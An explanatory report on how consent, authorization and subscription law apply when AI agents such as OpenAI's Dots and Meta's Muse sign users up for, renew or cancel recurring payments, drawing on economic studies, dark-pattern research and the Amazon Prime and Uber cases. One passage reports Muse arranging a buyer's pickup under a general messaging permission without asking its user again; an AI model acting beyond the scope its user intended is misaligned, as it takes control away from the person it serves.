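# Consent and Authorization When AI Agents Take On Subscriptions and Other Recurring Payments

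## What is a recurring commitment, and what changes when an agent makes it?

A recurring commitment is an arrangement under which charges to a person's account repeat until someone ends the arrangement or it expires. Streaming services, gym memberships, software licences and meal kits usually work this way. Until recently, a person made such a commitment directly, by seeing an offer, typing in card details and pressing a button. AI agents, programs built on language models that can browse websites, fill in forms and pay, can now take those steps for their users. An agent can start a subscription, let it renew, move it to another plan or cancel it. Lawmakers and payment companies designed their rules for human customers, and it is unclear what should count as the user's agreement when a program signed up and the charge arrives months later.

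### Negative options

Many recurring commitments use a negative option, a sales term that treats the customer's silence or failure to cancel as agreement to the next charge. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive selling, distinguishes four kinds of negative option.

- **Automatic renewal.** A reader buys a year of a newspaper. When the year ends, the publisher charges for another year unless the reader has cancelled.
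- **Free trial that turns into a paid plan.** A viewer gives a card number to get seven free days of a streaming service. On the eighth day the monthly price begins. Some sellers ask a token sum, such as $1, for the trial.
- **Continuity plan.** A customer agrees to receive coffee every month and pays for each delivery until they call a halt. Unlike the newspaper subscription, the plan has no fixed term that runs out and starts again.
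- **Prenotification plan.** A book club announces its next selection to members. Anyone who does not decline by the deadline receives the book and the bill.

Some recurring commitments have no negative option. Someone who buys a phone in 24 monthly instalments has a recurring commitment, but the payments stop after the last instalment, and nobody treats the buyer's silence as a new agreement.

### How sellers collect repeat charges

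Sellers collect most repeat charges through a stored card or a bank debit. With a stored card, the customer enters the card details once and agrees to let the seller keep them on file. On each billing date, the seller's payment company sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. With a bank debit, the customer gives the seller permission to collect from a bank account. The seller's bank then requests the money through a clearing system and usually receives it within a few days.

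In both cases the seller starts the charge, and the customer does nothing. When a customer sets up a scheduled transfer at their own bank, the bank sends the money, and the customer can stop it without asking the seller. The difference is easy to miss because all of these payments look much the same on a statement.

### Consent, authorization and authentication

Consent, authorization, and authentication are distinct. Consent is the user's informed agreement to the terms of a commitment. Authorization is permission to take a payment, or a kind of payment, from the user's account. Authentication is proof that a person or agent is who they claim to be.

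Suppose a shopper orders a $1 sample of face cream and confirms the order with a face scan. The shopper does not notice the faint print under the button, which adds a full jar every month at $89. A month later, the seller charges $89 to the stored card. The authentication worked correctly because the right person scanned their face, and the bank recognizes both the card and the seller. But the shopper never agreed to buy a jar every month. The seller will argue that the click permitted the later charges, and the shopper will deny it. The face scan cannot resolve the dispute because it contains no information about the terms.

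Authorization can also end while the obligations a person consented to continue. A gym member who tells the bank to stop paying the gym has withdrawn authorization but may still owe the fees under the contract. The term can be confusing because card companies also use "authorization" for the issuing bank's electronic approval of a charge. A bank can approve a charge that the cardholder never permitted.

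### Who schedules the next charge?

A user can give an agent a standing instruction, a rule set in advance to govern later purchases, renewals or cancellations. *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), an article in Subscription Insider, a trade publication for subscription businesses, gives two examples. In one, a customer tells an agent to keep ordering dog food but to spend at most $80 a month. In the other, the customer tells it to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises more than 10%. The payments behind these two similar instructions can work quite differently.

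The dog food instruction leads to agent-scheduled purchases, which are repeat purchases that the agent decides to make under rules the user set earlier. The user doesn't need a subscription with any pet shop. The agent works out when the food is running low, picks a bag and checks out, and the date and amount can change between orders. If the agent breaks down, the orders stop, and at worst the dog runs out of food.

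An ordinary software subscription produces seller-scheduled renewals, which are repeat charges that the seller starts from stored payment details. The software company will charge on the renewal date whether or not an agent is watching. If the user has told an agent to keep the subscription unless the price rises too far, the agent must check the new price and cancel in time if necessary. An agent that overlooks the price notice, or can no longer log in, leaves the user with the charge that the instruction was meant to prevent. The agent could instead switch off automatic renewal and buy each new term itself. The renewals would then become agent-scheduled purchases, and if the agent failed, the user would lose access to the software rather than pay an unwanted charge.

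If neither the user nor the agent acts, a seller-scheduled renewal still charges the user, but an agent-scheduled purchase does not happen. The agent-scheduled purchase is not a negative option in the usual sense, because no seller is treating the user's silence as agreement. However, the user's standing instruction remains in force until revocation, the user's withdrawal of consent or authorization. A user who set up the dog food instruction in January and gave the dog away in June will keep receiving dog food until they revoke the instruction.

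Short instructions also leave much unspecified. The $80 may or may not include delivery, "a month" may mean a calendar month or any thirty days, and the 10% may apply to last year's price or to the price at which the user joined. If the agent compares each year's price only with the previous year's, a $100 plan that goes up 9% annually never exceeds the 10% limit, but it costs about $154 after five increases.

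Spending limits add another difficulty. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a series of $70 purchases under a monthly cap. The first three may fit within the cap and the fourth may exceed it. The fourth purchase still passes authentication because the payment credential is valid, and the merchant has done nothing wrong, but the agent is no longer authorized to make it. Detecting this requires a running total, which the seller and the bank do not ordinarily have.

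In September 2026, EMVCo, the technical standards body owned jointly by six card networks, released a draft framework that identifies recurring purchases and cumulative budgets as cases where payment companies must track the user's intent over time. It proposes a shared service where these companies could register and look up what a user has allowed. The draft imposes no duties on sellers, as Subscription Insider notes, and detailed specifications may or may not follow. Related efforts use mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay.

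### The parties

An ordinary subscription involves a user, a seller, at least one payment company and the user's bank. Using an agent adds the agent itself and its provider, the company that supplies and runs it. The agent is software and has no money or legal personality of its own. The provider has its own contract with the user and decides which sellers the agent can reach, when the agent must ask for approval and what records it keeps.

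ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, is an example of how these parties work together. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user adds a card once. When the agent has a purchase ready, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with, for example, a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI, as agent provider, gets a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the seller handles the real card details. The seller still controls prices, delivery and returns, and the user keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

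### What consumer agents can do in late 2026

The agents that use this wallet include OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants that keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI made them available on its $20-a-month Plus plan. Before then, personal accounts needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100, except for a limited test among Plus users in November. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots can take on "ongoing responsibilities". The company's examples include catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, and noticing that the price of a recently bought television has dropped by $300 and starting a refund request once the user approves.

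*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can also fill in saved website logins with the user's permission. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers can have the Dot check out through ChatGPT Wallet, but they must approve every purchase. Permissions for connected apps are looser. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists one setting that makes ChatGPT always ask before it reads or changes anything, and another that lets it read without asking.

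A Dot's profile page lists what the Dot is working on and monitoring, and users can remove tasks there. Of the two instructions above, removing the dog food task would end the purchases, but removing the task of watching software prices would leave the subscriptions running with nobody checking them.

Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. It launched on 8 September 2026 and can send email, fill out forms and pay at checkout through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026). Muse launched in the United Kingdom on 24 November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta promises a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Muse also needs the user's approval before it sends an email, according to Faisal's *Meta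 Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026).

Both companies have therefore started cautiously, which probably suits their customers, since most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). Sellers also limit the agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and Constantin reports that United Airlines has announced a block on agents booking tickets.

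### Where the usual picture breaks

People usually assume that a subscriber had the chance to read the terms, pressed the button to sign up, and can later find the charge on a statement. When an agent handles the subscription, the customer may not be involved in any of these steps.

When an agent works through a sign-up page, the user may not see the terms and learns only what the agent or the approval screen passes on. A screen showing the items, the total and the card covers most of what matters for a one-time purchase such as a kettle. For a free trial, though, the same screen shows a total of zero and leaves out next month's price. Unless it also shows that price and how to cancel, the user can approve an accurate summary without knowing about the recurring commitment.

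The user may also be absent when the payment happens. EMVCo describes cases in which a consumer sets limits for an agent and is not present when the agent pays within them. Customers are also absent for ordinary renewals, but they have already accepted a particular seller and product. With an agent-scheduled purchase, the agent may choose both while the user is absent. Dots and Muse now prevent this by requiring users to approve every purchase the agent makes. This approval does not cover renewals scheduled by the seller. A user who approves the first month of a subscription is not asked to approve the second, because the seller starts that charge without the agent. Approval of every purchase is also unlikely to last. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

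Later charges may then go unnoticed. Receipts and renewal reminders usually arrive by email, and users are now connecting their inboxes to agents that sort their messages. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. A reminder sent to one of these addresses will reach the user only if the agent forwards it.

A general permission can lead to a specific act that the user did not foresee, as happened with Muse in a case that involved no payment. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had switched on a standing setting that let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. In late September 2026, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from Robb's building while Robb was out, and the buyer left empty-handed after about 20 minutes. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace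 Replies* (2026). This is Robb's account, although The Guardian reviewed the messages. The misunderstanding came to light within the hour because a buyer turned up, but a $12 monthly charge can run for a year before anyone asks about it.

Agents can also make charges easier to notice. The help index for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* lists a feature that lets US users connect their financial accounts and review their spending and subscriptions. If the provider has built the agent to report renewals, a user may spot a forgotten one sooner than someone who never opens a bank statement.

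## Why do people pay for subscriptions they do not want?

Unwanted subscriptions were a problem long before AI agents. In the United Kingdom, about 5.8% of active subscriptions are unwanted, according to BCLP's *UK government targets subscription traps*, a law firm's summary of a government impact assessment. Consumers spend about £1.6 billion a year on these contracts, which number an estimated 9.7 million, or roughly £14 a month per contract. The assessment lists trials that roll over into paid plans among the main sources.

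The usual explanation is that people forget. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theoretical paper on free trials, cites a Forbes survey in which nearly half of respondents blamed forgetting. But surveys measure this poorly, because people cannot report a subscription they have forgotten. Economists have therefore looked at what subscribers do when something forces them to decide.

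### What a replaced card reveals

When a payment card expires or is lost and the bank issues a new one, the details a seller has stored usually stop working. The subscriber must then enter the new details or lose the service, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. A card's expiry date is unrelated to how much its owner enjoys a streaming service. If cancellations jump in the month when cards are replaced, many of the people who leave had probably stopped wanting the service earlier but had not cancelled.

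In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) treated card replacements as a natural experiment. They used records from a large US card network for August 2017 to December 2021 to study ten big subscription services, which they are not allowed to name, in areas such as entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. Their final sample had 635,021 account-service pairs. In each pair, the bank had replaced the card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

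The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. People had not simply moved their spending to another card, since their purchases of groceries and petrol on the new card returned fully to their old level.

To estimate the jump's effect in money, the researchers built a model in which subscribers review a subscription only in some months and cancel if it is no longer worth the price. The model assumes that everyone reviews the subscription after a card replacement. It fits the data best if subscribers otherwise review in 18% of months on average, or once every five or six months. The figure ranges from about 5% for the least often reviewed service to 50% for the most often reviewed.

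The researchers then simulated ten years of payments, once with this level of attention and once with subscribers who review every month. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average. The increase was only 14% for one service but reached 230% for another, because that service's subscribers who would have left after about 4 months stayed for 14 months.

A second model assumes that subscribers always pay attention but find it a nuisance to cancel or to enter a new card. It fits the data about as well and gives an average increase of 120%. Card records cannot show which model is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more but call the evidence circumstantial. The drop at card replacement was sharper among the 1.4% of cardholders who had taken a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

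Both estimates take the original subscribers as given. Some people who know they will forget to cancel will refuse to sign up, so the seller gets no money from them and card records do not show the lost subscriptions.

### Do people see it coming?

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment at a large European newspaper. From May to August 2018, the newspaper showed randomly assigned trial offers to 1,389,869 readers who had reached its paywall. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. Trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Readers had to enter payment details in every group analysed; the researchers excluded one group because a technical error had removed this step. After the trial, all readers faced the same prices, €19.99 for the first two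 months and then €34.99 a month. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020.

When the offer renewed automatically, 35% fewer readers subscribed during the trial period, even though automatic renewal should not matter to a reader who is sure of cancelling in time. Raising the trial price by €4 would have had about the same effect. The readers who stayed away mostly did not come back later, and over the whole period automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. These percentages compare small groups, since fewer than 4 in 1,000 readers subscribed during the trial period under any offer.

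Miller and colleagues estimate that readers who did accept a renewing trial, but no longer wanted the subscription, had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel it. At that rate, 38% of unwilling subscribers would still be paying after six months. The card records gave a similar estimate, that subscribers were inattentive in 82% of months, although the two studies used different methods in different markets.

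The researchers also estimated how many readers wrongly expect to cancel on time. In their main model, 46% of readers are prone to inaction, and only 8% of those make this mistake, though other versions of the estimate put that share as high as 17%. The others who are prone to inaction know their own habits and accept a renewing trial only if the cheap weeks seem worth the risk. People who overrate themselves sign up more readily, so they are up to five times as common among those who take renewing trials as among readers in general. A study that looks only at existing subscribers, as the card study does, will therefore overstate how naive consumers are.

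An unwanted payment is, on its own, poor evidence that consent was missing. Someone who understands the renewal terms, suspects they will forget to cancel, and takes the trial anyway has given informed agreement, even though they may not want the charge that arrives in month five.

Although the readers' caution meant fewer subscribers, the newspaper still earned about 2.5 cents more per reader from offers that renewed automatically than from offers that lapsed. By month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant, but a manager who judges an offer by its first year of revenue would keep automatic renewal. Sellers may also be able to influence how much customers forget. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* models a seller who chooses the length of a trial mainly for its effect on customers' attention. Nobody has shown that sellers do this deliberately,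 and in the newspaper experiment a four-week trial instead of a two-week one had only a modest lasting effect.

### Designs that create unwanted subscriptions

The newspaper told readers about the renewal terms before they signed up. Other sellers rely on customers not knowing the terms, or on wearing them down. They use dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not make if they were informed and unhindered. Five dark patterns matter most for subscriptions.

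Hidden renewal terms mislead customers at sign-up. The page shows the trial price in large type and puts the recurring price in pale text under the button or behind a link. The customer believes they are making a single purchase, as the buyer of the $1 face cream did.

When an option is preselected, the seller makes the choice and the customer has to undo it. A pre-ticked box may add a yearly plan, insurance or automatic renewal. Customers who do not notice the box get whatever it adds, and the seller records it as their choice.

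Forced continuity begins with a trial that requires a card. When the trial ends, the seller starts charging without a clear warning. A trial that turns into a paid subscription can be fair if the seller describes it openly. It becomes a dark pattern when the seller conceals the change or makes it hard to cancel in time. Unlike hidden terms, forced continuity can also catch people who read everything when they signed up, because the charge comes several weeks later.

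Obstruction makes leaving harder than joining. A customer who subscribed with one click may have to search through menus, write a letter or call during office hours to cancel. In the newspaper experiment, readers could cancel by phone, email, letter or a contact page, while those whose trial was lapsing could renew by clicking one link in an email. The FTC alleged that Amazon obstructed people who tried to leave Prime.

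When customers try to cancel, some companies show them a series of retention offers, each proposing a discount, a pause or a cheaper plan, with a prominent button for staying. One offer can be useful, but after several, some people give up and others close the page, wrongly believing they have cancelled.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well such designs work. They offered a data protection and identity theft plan to a representative sample of American consumers, who were told only afterwards that the offer was not real. The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the page recommended accepting, and anyone who wanted to decline had to go through further screens. The aggressive version added more screens with enforced waiting times and a confusingly worded question.

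Strahilevitz (2022), in slides on the website of California's privacy regulator, reports that 11% of the control group accepted the plan. The mild version raised acceptance to 26% and the aggressive version to 42%. Some participants abandoned the experiment, perhaps out of irritation. If they count as refusals, acceptance falls to 25% for the mild version and 37% for the aggressive version, and stays at 11% for the control group.

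The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, which might deter a company that cares about its reputation. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without a backlash, and less educated participants were especially susceptible to it. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act at once had no effect. When the page used dark patterns, the plan's price did not affect how many people accepted. Nobody paid, so the experiments measure sign-ups and not how long people would have kept the plan.

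These designs are common. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network examined the subscription websites and apps of 642 businesses, and the FTC announced the results in July 2024. About 76% of the businesses used at least one possible dark pattern, and 67% used several. In a parallel review, 26 privacy authorities looked for designs that encourage people to give up personal information and found at least one on most of the sites and apps they examined. The authorities did not decide whether any of these designs broke the law, and these counts do not measure how many customers paid because of them.

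### Do reminders and easier cancellation help?

For the most direct estimate, Einav and colleagues used their models to simulate ending subscriptions every six months unless the subscriber chose to continue. The extra revenue that sellers earn from inertia fell by 45% in the inattention model and by 48% in the other. The simulation holds prices and sign-ups fixed, although sellers might respond to such a rule by charging more. The rule is also stronger than a reminder, because it stops the payments of subscribers who do nothing.

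The newspaper experiment offers indirect evidence. About five days before a lapsing trial ended, the newspaper emailed the reader a renewal link, then sent several more emails if the reader did nothing. Few of the extra readers these trials attracted stayed on. People who receive a clear prompt and can leave by doing nothing mostly leave. It is less certain that the same emails would have led readers on renewing trials to cancel, because those readers would have had to act. Miller and colleagues suggest that sellers who credibly promise timely reminders and easy cancellation might gain customers and revenue, because fewer people would avoid their offers.

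Since July 2022, Germany has required an online cancellation button to make cancelling easier. Six months later, vzbv's *Verbraucherprobleme mit dem Kündigungsbutton* (2023), a paper by the federation of German consumer organisations, described complaints from people who could not find the button. When vzbv staff checked the websites, some still had no button, and others had one that the seller may have added after the complaint. In 2025 many sellers still had not implemented the button properly, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's note on recent court rulings. These reports cover compliance and do not show how much money the button has saved subscribers where it works.

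The British government expects its subscription rules to save consumers about £400 million a year, BCLP reports, which is a quarter of what they now spend on unwanted subscriptions. But the Regulatory Policy Committee (2023), which reviews the government's impact assessments, found a risk that the assessment published with the original bill had overestimated how much the rules would reduce unwanted subscriptions.

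### Is automatic renewal what customers want?

Sellers reply that renewal by default is convenient. Few people want to confirm their music service or home alarm every month, and someone who loses a wanted service because they missed an email is also harmed. Einav and colleagues accept this and doubt that requiring customers to actively renew each month would be a good rule. In their simulation of fully attentive subscribers, more than a fifth of the customers of four services did not cancel within ten years. The British figures also suggest that around 94% of active subscriptions are wanted.

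That last number is hard to reconcile with the American card study, in which a service with the average 87% increase would get nearly half of its revenue from inertia. The two figures measure different things. The card study's figure covers ten large services and counts every month in which the service was worth even slightly less to the subscriber than its price. Counts of unwanted subscriptions will be too low if they depend on people remembering what they pay for. The true share probably lies between the two figures and varies greatly by service.

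A better test is what people do after a subscription ends. If automatic renewal mainly protects people from losing services they value, those who drop out should soon return. In the card records, about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more started paying again during the study period. Some of the others may have meant to return and never got round to it, but most seem not to have missed the service much.

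Usage data also suggest that some people pay for subscriptions they do not want. Miller and colleagues compared 85 newspaper readers from a renewing trial with 75 from a lapsing trial, all of whom had a subscription in the two weeks after the trial period. During those weeks, about half of the renewing-trial group never opened the newspaper's website, against 9% of the other group, and the renewing-trial group viewed 62% fewer pages on average. The groups are small and two weeks is a short time. Non-use would also mean less for a home alarm, which people pay for in the hope of not needing it. But it is difficult to see what the readers who never visited the newspaper's website were getting for €34.99 a month.

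In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the card study, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but adds that it is unclear how bad this is. The sellers' reply is therefore right about many subscribers but not about a large minority, and a stored card does not show which group its owner is in.

### Which causes could an agent remove?

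Inattention is probably the largest cause, and the one an agent is best suited to remove, because an agent can check every renewal date and price each month. The simulated subscribers who review each subscription monthly behave much like users of a perfect agent, and they left the most inertia-dependent service after about 4 months instead of 14. However, those subscribers also know what the service is worth to them. An agent has to ask the user or infer this from how often they open the app, and it can check only the subscriptions it knows about.

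Reducing the effort of cancelling is the next most promising way for agents to help. An agent can work through menus, wait on hold and decline a fifth retention offer as easily as the first. However, a seller can insist on speaking to the account holder or block agents altogether. Removing the effort may also achieve less than people expect. The newspaper study estimated the cost of cancelling, in trouble and time, at only about 22 cents, with a plausible range from 2 to 76 cents. In any given month, most unwilling subscribers in that study failed to cancel because they did not try.

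An agent does not tire of reading, but that is of limited use against deception. An agent that reads the whole page will find a price in pale text and a ticked box, and it can tell the user about both. But it cannot find a term the seller left out, and misleading wording may mislead a language model as well as a person. Researchers have to test that effect on agents directly.

An agent could also make people less cautious about trials that renew automatically. Many newspaper readers turned down the renewing trial because they did not trust themselves to cancel it. A user who trusts an agent to cancel has less reason to refuse such offers and will probably accept more of them. If the agent then misses the cancellation date, the user pays for a subscription they would otherwise have refused.

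## What do subscription laws require of sellers?

Subscription laws govern what a seller must disclose before sign-up, what form the customer's consent must take, what notice the seller must give before a renewal, and how cancelling must work. A seller that follows these rules may legally earn money from customers who forget to cancel. The laws differ most on notice. California requires sellers to send a reminder every year, while federal law requires none for online subscriptions.

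### ROSCA and the older federal rules

The central federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, known as ROSCA, which Congress passed in 2010. It covers anything sold on the internet through a negative option. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021), a seller has three duties:

1. It "provides text that clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms of the transaction" before it obtains the customer's billing information.
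2. It obtains the customer's "express informed consent" before charging a card or account.
3. It provides "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges.

ROSCA does not define "express informed consent" or "simple mechanisms". On an ordinary reading, "express" means that a seller cannot treat silence as agreement to join. "Informed" means that consent depends on what the seller disclosed, so a click on a page that hid the monthly price should not count. The buyer of the $1 face cream clicked, but the seller would struggle to show that the click was informed. One valid consent at the start covers all later charges, even if the buyer stays silent, and ROSCA does not require notice before a renewal.

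Congress set more exact rules for offers from a second company. Suppose a customer buys flowers online and then sees an advertisement for another company's discount club. The florist may not pass the customer's card details to the club, according to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice that reviews the existing law. The club must collect the full account number itself, along with the customer's name, address and contact details, and the customer must take a further step to show agreement. Customers are unlikely to join without noticing if they have to enter their card number again.

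ROSCA also lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds in subscription cases, because a breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule. The agency had long used another provision to win refunds in court, but the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the provision did not allow them.

Other federal laws cover some of the sales that ROSCA leaves out. Telephone sellers must tell customers the date of each charge and how to avoid it. Recurring debits from a bank account need the customer's written authorization. The general ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies in every medium, and several courts have held that billing people without their express informed consent is unfair.

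The FTC's Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and covers only prenotification plans, such as book clubs. Sellers must disclose seven terms, including any minimum purchase and how to refuse a selection, and must give members at least ten days to refuse. Members therefore get a warning before every charge, which ROSCA does not guarantee. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that only 25 sellers were subject to the rule.

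### The click-to-cancel rule

In October 2024 the FTC voted three to two to extend the 1973 rule to every kind of negative option, whether offered online, by phone, by post or in person. People called the new version the click-to-cancel rule, although it covered more than cancellation.

The rule banned sellers from misrepresenting any material fact. Sellers had to state, right beside the consent box or button, that charges would continue unless the customer cancelled, how much the charges would be, when the deadline for cancelling was and where to cancel. Customers had to agree to the negative option separately from the rest of the purchase. The face cream seller, for example, would have needed one agreement to the $1 sample and another to the $89 jars. Sellers had to keep records of consent for three years, but most could avoid this by using a tick box or signature. Cancelling had to be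 at least as easy as signing up and had to stop the charges immediately. The 2023 draft also required reminders, but the final rule did not.

On 8 July 2025, six days before sellers had to comply with every part of the FTC's amended rule, a federal appeals court vacated it. In *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Eighth Circuit ruled that the FTC had failed to publish a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC must publish this analysis if an amended rule will affect the national economy by $100 million a year or more. The agency had estimated a smaller effect because most sellers already had some kind of disclosure, consent procedure and way to cancel.

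An administrative law judge who held hearings on the costs disagreed. The FTC believed that 106,000 businesses used negative options. Divided among them, $100 million is about $943 each, enough for roughly 23 hours of the cheapest professional help, and the judge thought it unrealistic that businesses could comply for less. The FTC accepted the finding but did not write the preliminary analysis. It published only the final analysis, together with the finished rule.

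The FTC argued that the omission had done no harm, because even its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The Eighth Circuit replied that businesses had lost the chance to argue for other options while the agency might still have changed its mind. The court also said that excusing the mistake could encourage the FTC to start with unrealistically low estimates to avoid the extra work. The judges said they did not endorse deceptive subscription practices, and they did not decide whether the FTC had the power to make such a broad rule.

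The decision therefore leaves the FTC free to propose the same duties again with the proper analysis, but a second attempt could still fail. The judges remarked that the agency had tried to bring its general standards on unfair and deceptive conduct into a rulemaking process with stricter conditions, and opponents will probably quote that remark if they challenge a new rule in court.

### The FTC starts again

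The FTC defended the rule on appeal, even though its chairman by then, Andrew Ferguson, was one of the two commissioners who had voted against it. In March 2026 the agency opened a new rulemaking. It reported that complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. It asked whether to bring back any of the vacated provisions, write different ones, or rely on educating consumers and businesses instead. It also asked whether offering discounts to people who are trying to cancel is unfair.

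The public had until 13 April 2026 to comment. The advance notice is only the first stage of rulemaking and contains no draft rule. The previous attempt took five years, from an advance notice in October 2019 to a final rule in October 2024.

The notice does not mention AI agents. The FTC's closest question is whether third parties take part in enrolling customers or in cancelling for them. Its examples are payment services, subscription management providers and companies that manage customer relationships. A consumer's agent could fit the wording, but the FTC also asks what role such companies have in making sure that sellers comply with the law, so it probably meant sellers' contractors.

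### The Amazon Prime case

Without a new rule, courts decide case by case what ROSCA's short phrases mean. The largest case so far, over Amazon's paid Prime membership, began in June 2023. In its announcement, the FTC alleged that Amazon had made it hard for shoppers to find the option to buy without joining, and that in some cases the button that completed the purchase did not make clear that it also started a membership.

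Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. According to Courthouse News' summary of the complaint, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options, and Amazon offered discounts and other reasons to stay along the way. Amazon staff called this process "Iliad". The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler versions because those versions hurt the company's results. Amazon changed the process for at least some members shortly before the FTC sued.

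Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the complaint "weak tea" and said its main evidence was the difference between two clicks and six (ITIF, 2023). A click count is thin evidence, since six clicks need not take long, but Amazon's internal documents were more damaging. According to the FTC, employees described "subscription driving" as "a bit of a shady world" and leading people into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

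Eight days before the case ended, the judge issued a partial ruling that Prime was subject to ROSCA and that Amazon obtained customers' billing information before it disclosed all the terms. Amazon had argued that it showed the terms in time, because customers saw them before agreeing to let it use their billing information for Prime. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*, an article from Value Added Resource, quotes the judge's conclusion that the FTC's evidence was enough to decide the point without a trial. Under this ruling, a shop that already has a customer's card on file when it first shows a subscription's terms may be too late to satisfy ROSCA's first duty.

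Amazon and the FTC settled two days after the trial opened in September 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), so no jury decided whether the sign-up pages had obtained consent or whether the old cancellation process was simple. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

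Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025), the settlement also identifies people who never meant to join, largely by how little they used Prime. People who had signed up through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12 months got their fees back automatically, up to $51. Others who had used no more than ten benefits could file a claim confirming that they had joined by accident or had tried and failed to cancel. Low use is imperfect evidence, since some people join deliberately and then hardly use the service. But a click doesn't show whether a customer understood the page, and the seller already has the usage data.

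The order requires a clear button for declining Prime, so Amazon may no longer label it with words like "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The button for accepting must refer to Prime, and the sign-up page must show the price and the automatic renewal. Amazon must let members cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that these duties bind Amazon for ten years and cover only Prime in the United States. Other sellers can still read them as a guide to how the FTC interprets ROSCA. If the agency adopts a new negative option rule, that rule will replace these duties.

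### The Uber case

The FTC (2025) sued Uber in April 2025 over Uber One, a membership that offers discounts on rides and deliveries. It alleged that Uber promised savings of $25 a month without subtracting the membership fee of up to $9.99, and put important terms in small grey text. Some customers said Uber charged them before their free trial ended, and one said Uber charged them even though they had no account.

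Cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions, according to the complaint. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *FTC Uber lawsuit* reports that the FTC's minimum is 12 actions on seven screens, and that the higher number of screens applies in the last 48 hours before the billing date. Even the minimum is twice the number of clicks that Prime members allegedly needed. Making cancellation harder just before the charge is particularly harmful, because that is when a reminder or a calendar entry is most likely to prompt people to cancel.

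Uber says that its sign-up and cancellation processes are clear, simple and lawful, and that it does not charge anyone without consent. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC in an amended complaint and asked for civil penalties. A trial should take place in 2027, according to Levine (2026), in *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups*, and customers filed a separate proposed class action on 1 October 2026. If the FTC's case reaches a verdict, sellers may learn how much effort a "simple mechanism" can demand, a question the Amazon settlement left open.

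### California and New York City

States can require more of sellers than federal law does, and California's Automatic Renewal Law is among the most detailed state laws. Its latest amendments apply to contracts made, changed or extended in or after July 2025. The seller must present the renewal terms close to the request for consent and obtain the customer's express affirmative consent specifically to those terms. It must keep proof of that consent for at least three years or until one year after the contract ends, whichever is later.

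Sellers must remind customers once a year what they are paying for, how much they are charged and how often, and how to cancel. If the first term lasts a year or longer, sellers must also send a notice 15 to 45 days before it renews. They must give customers 7 to 30 days' notice before a price change. This price notice would be especially useful to an agent instructed to cancel after a 10% price rise, because it states the new price while there is still time to cancel.

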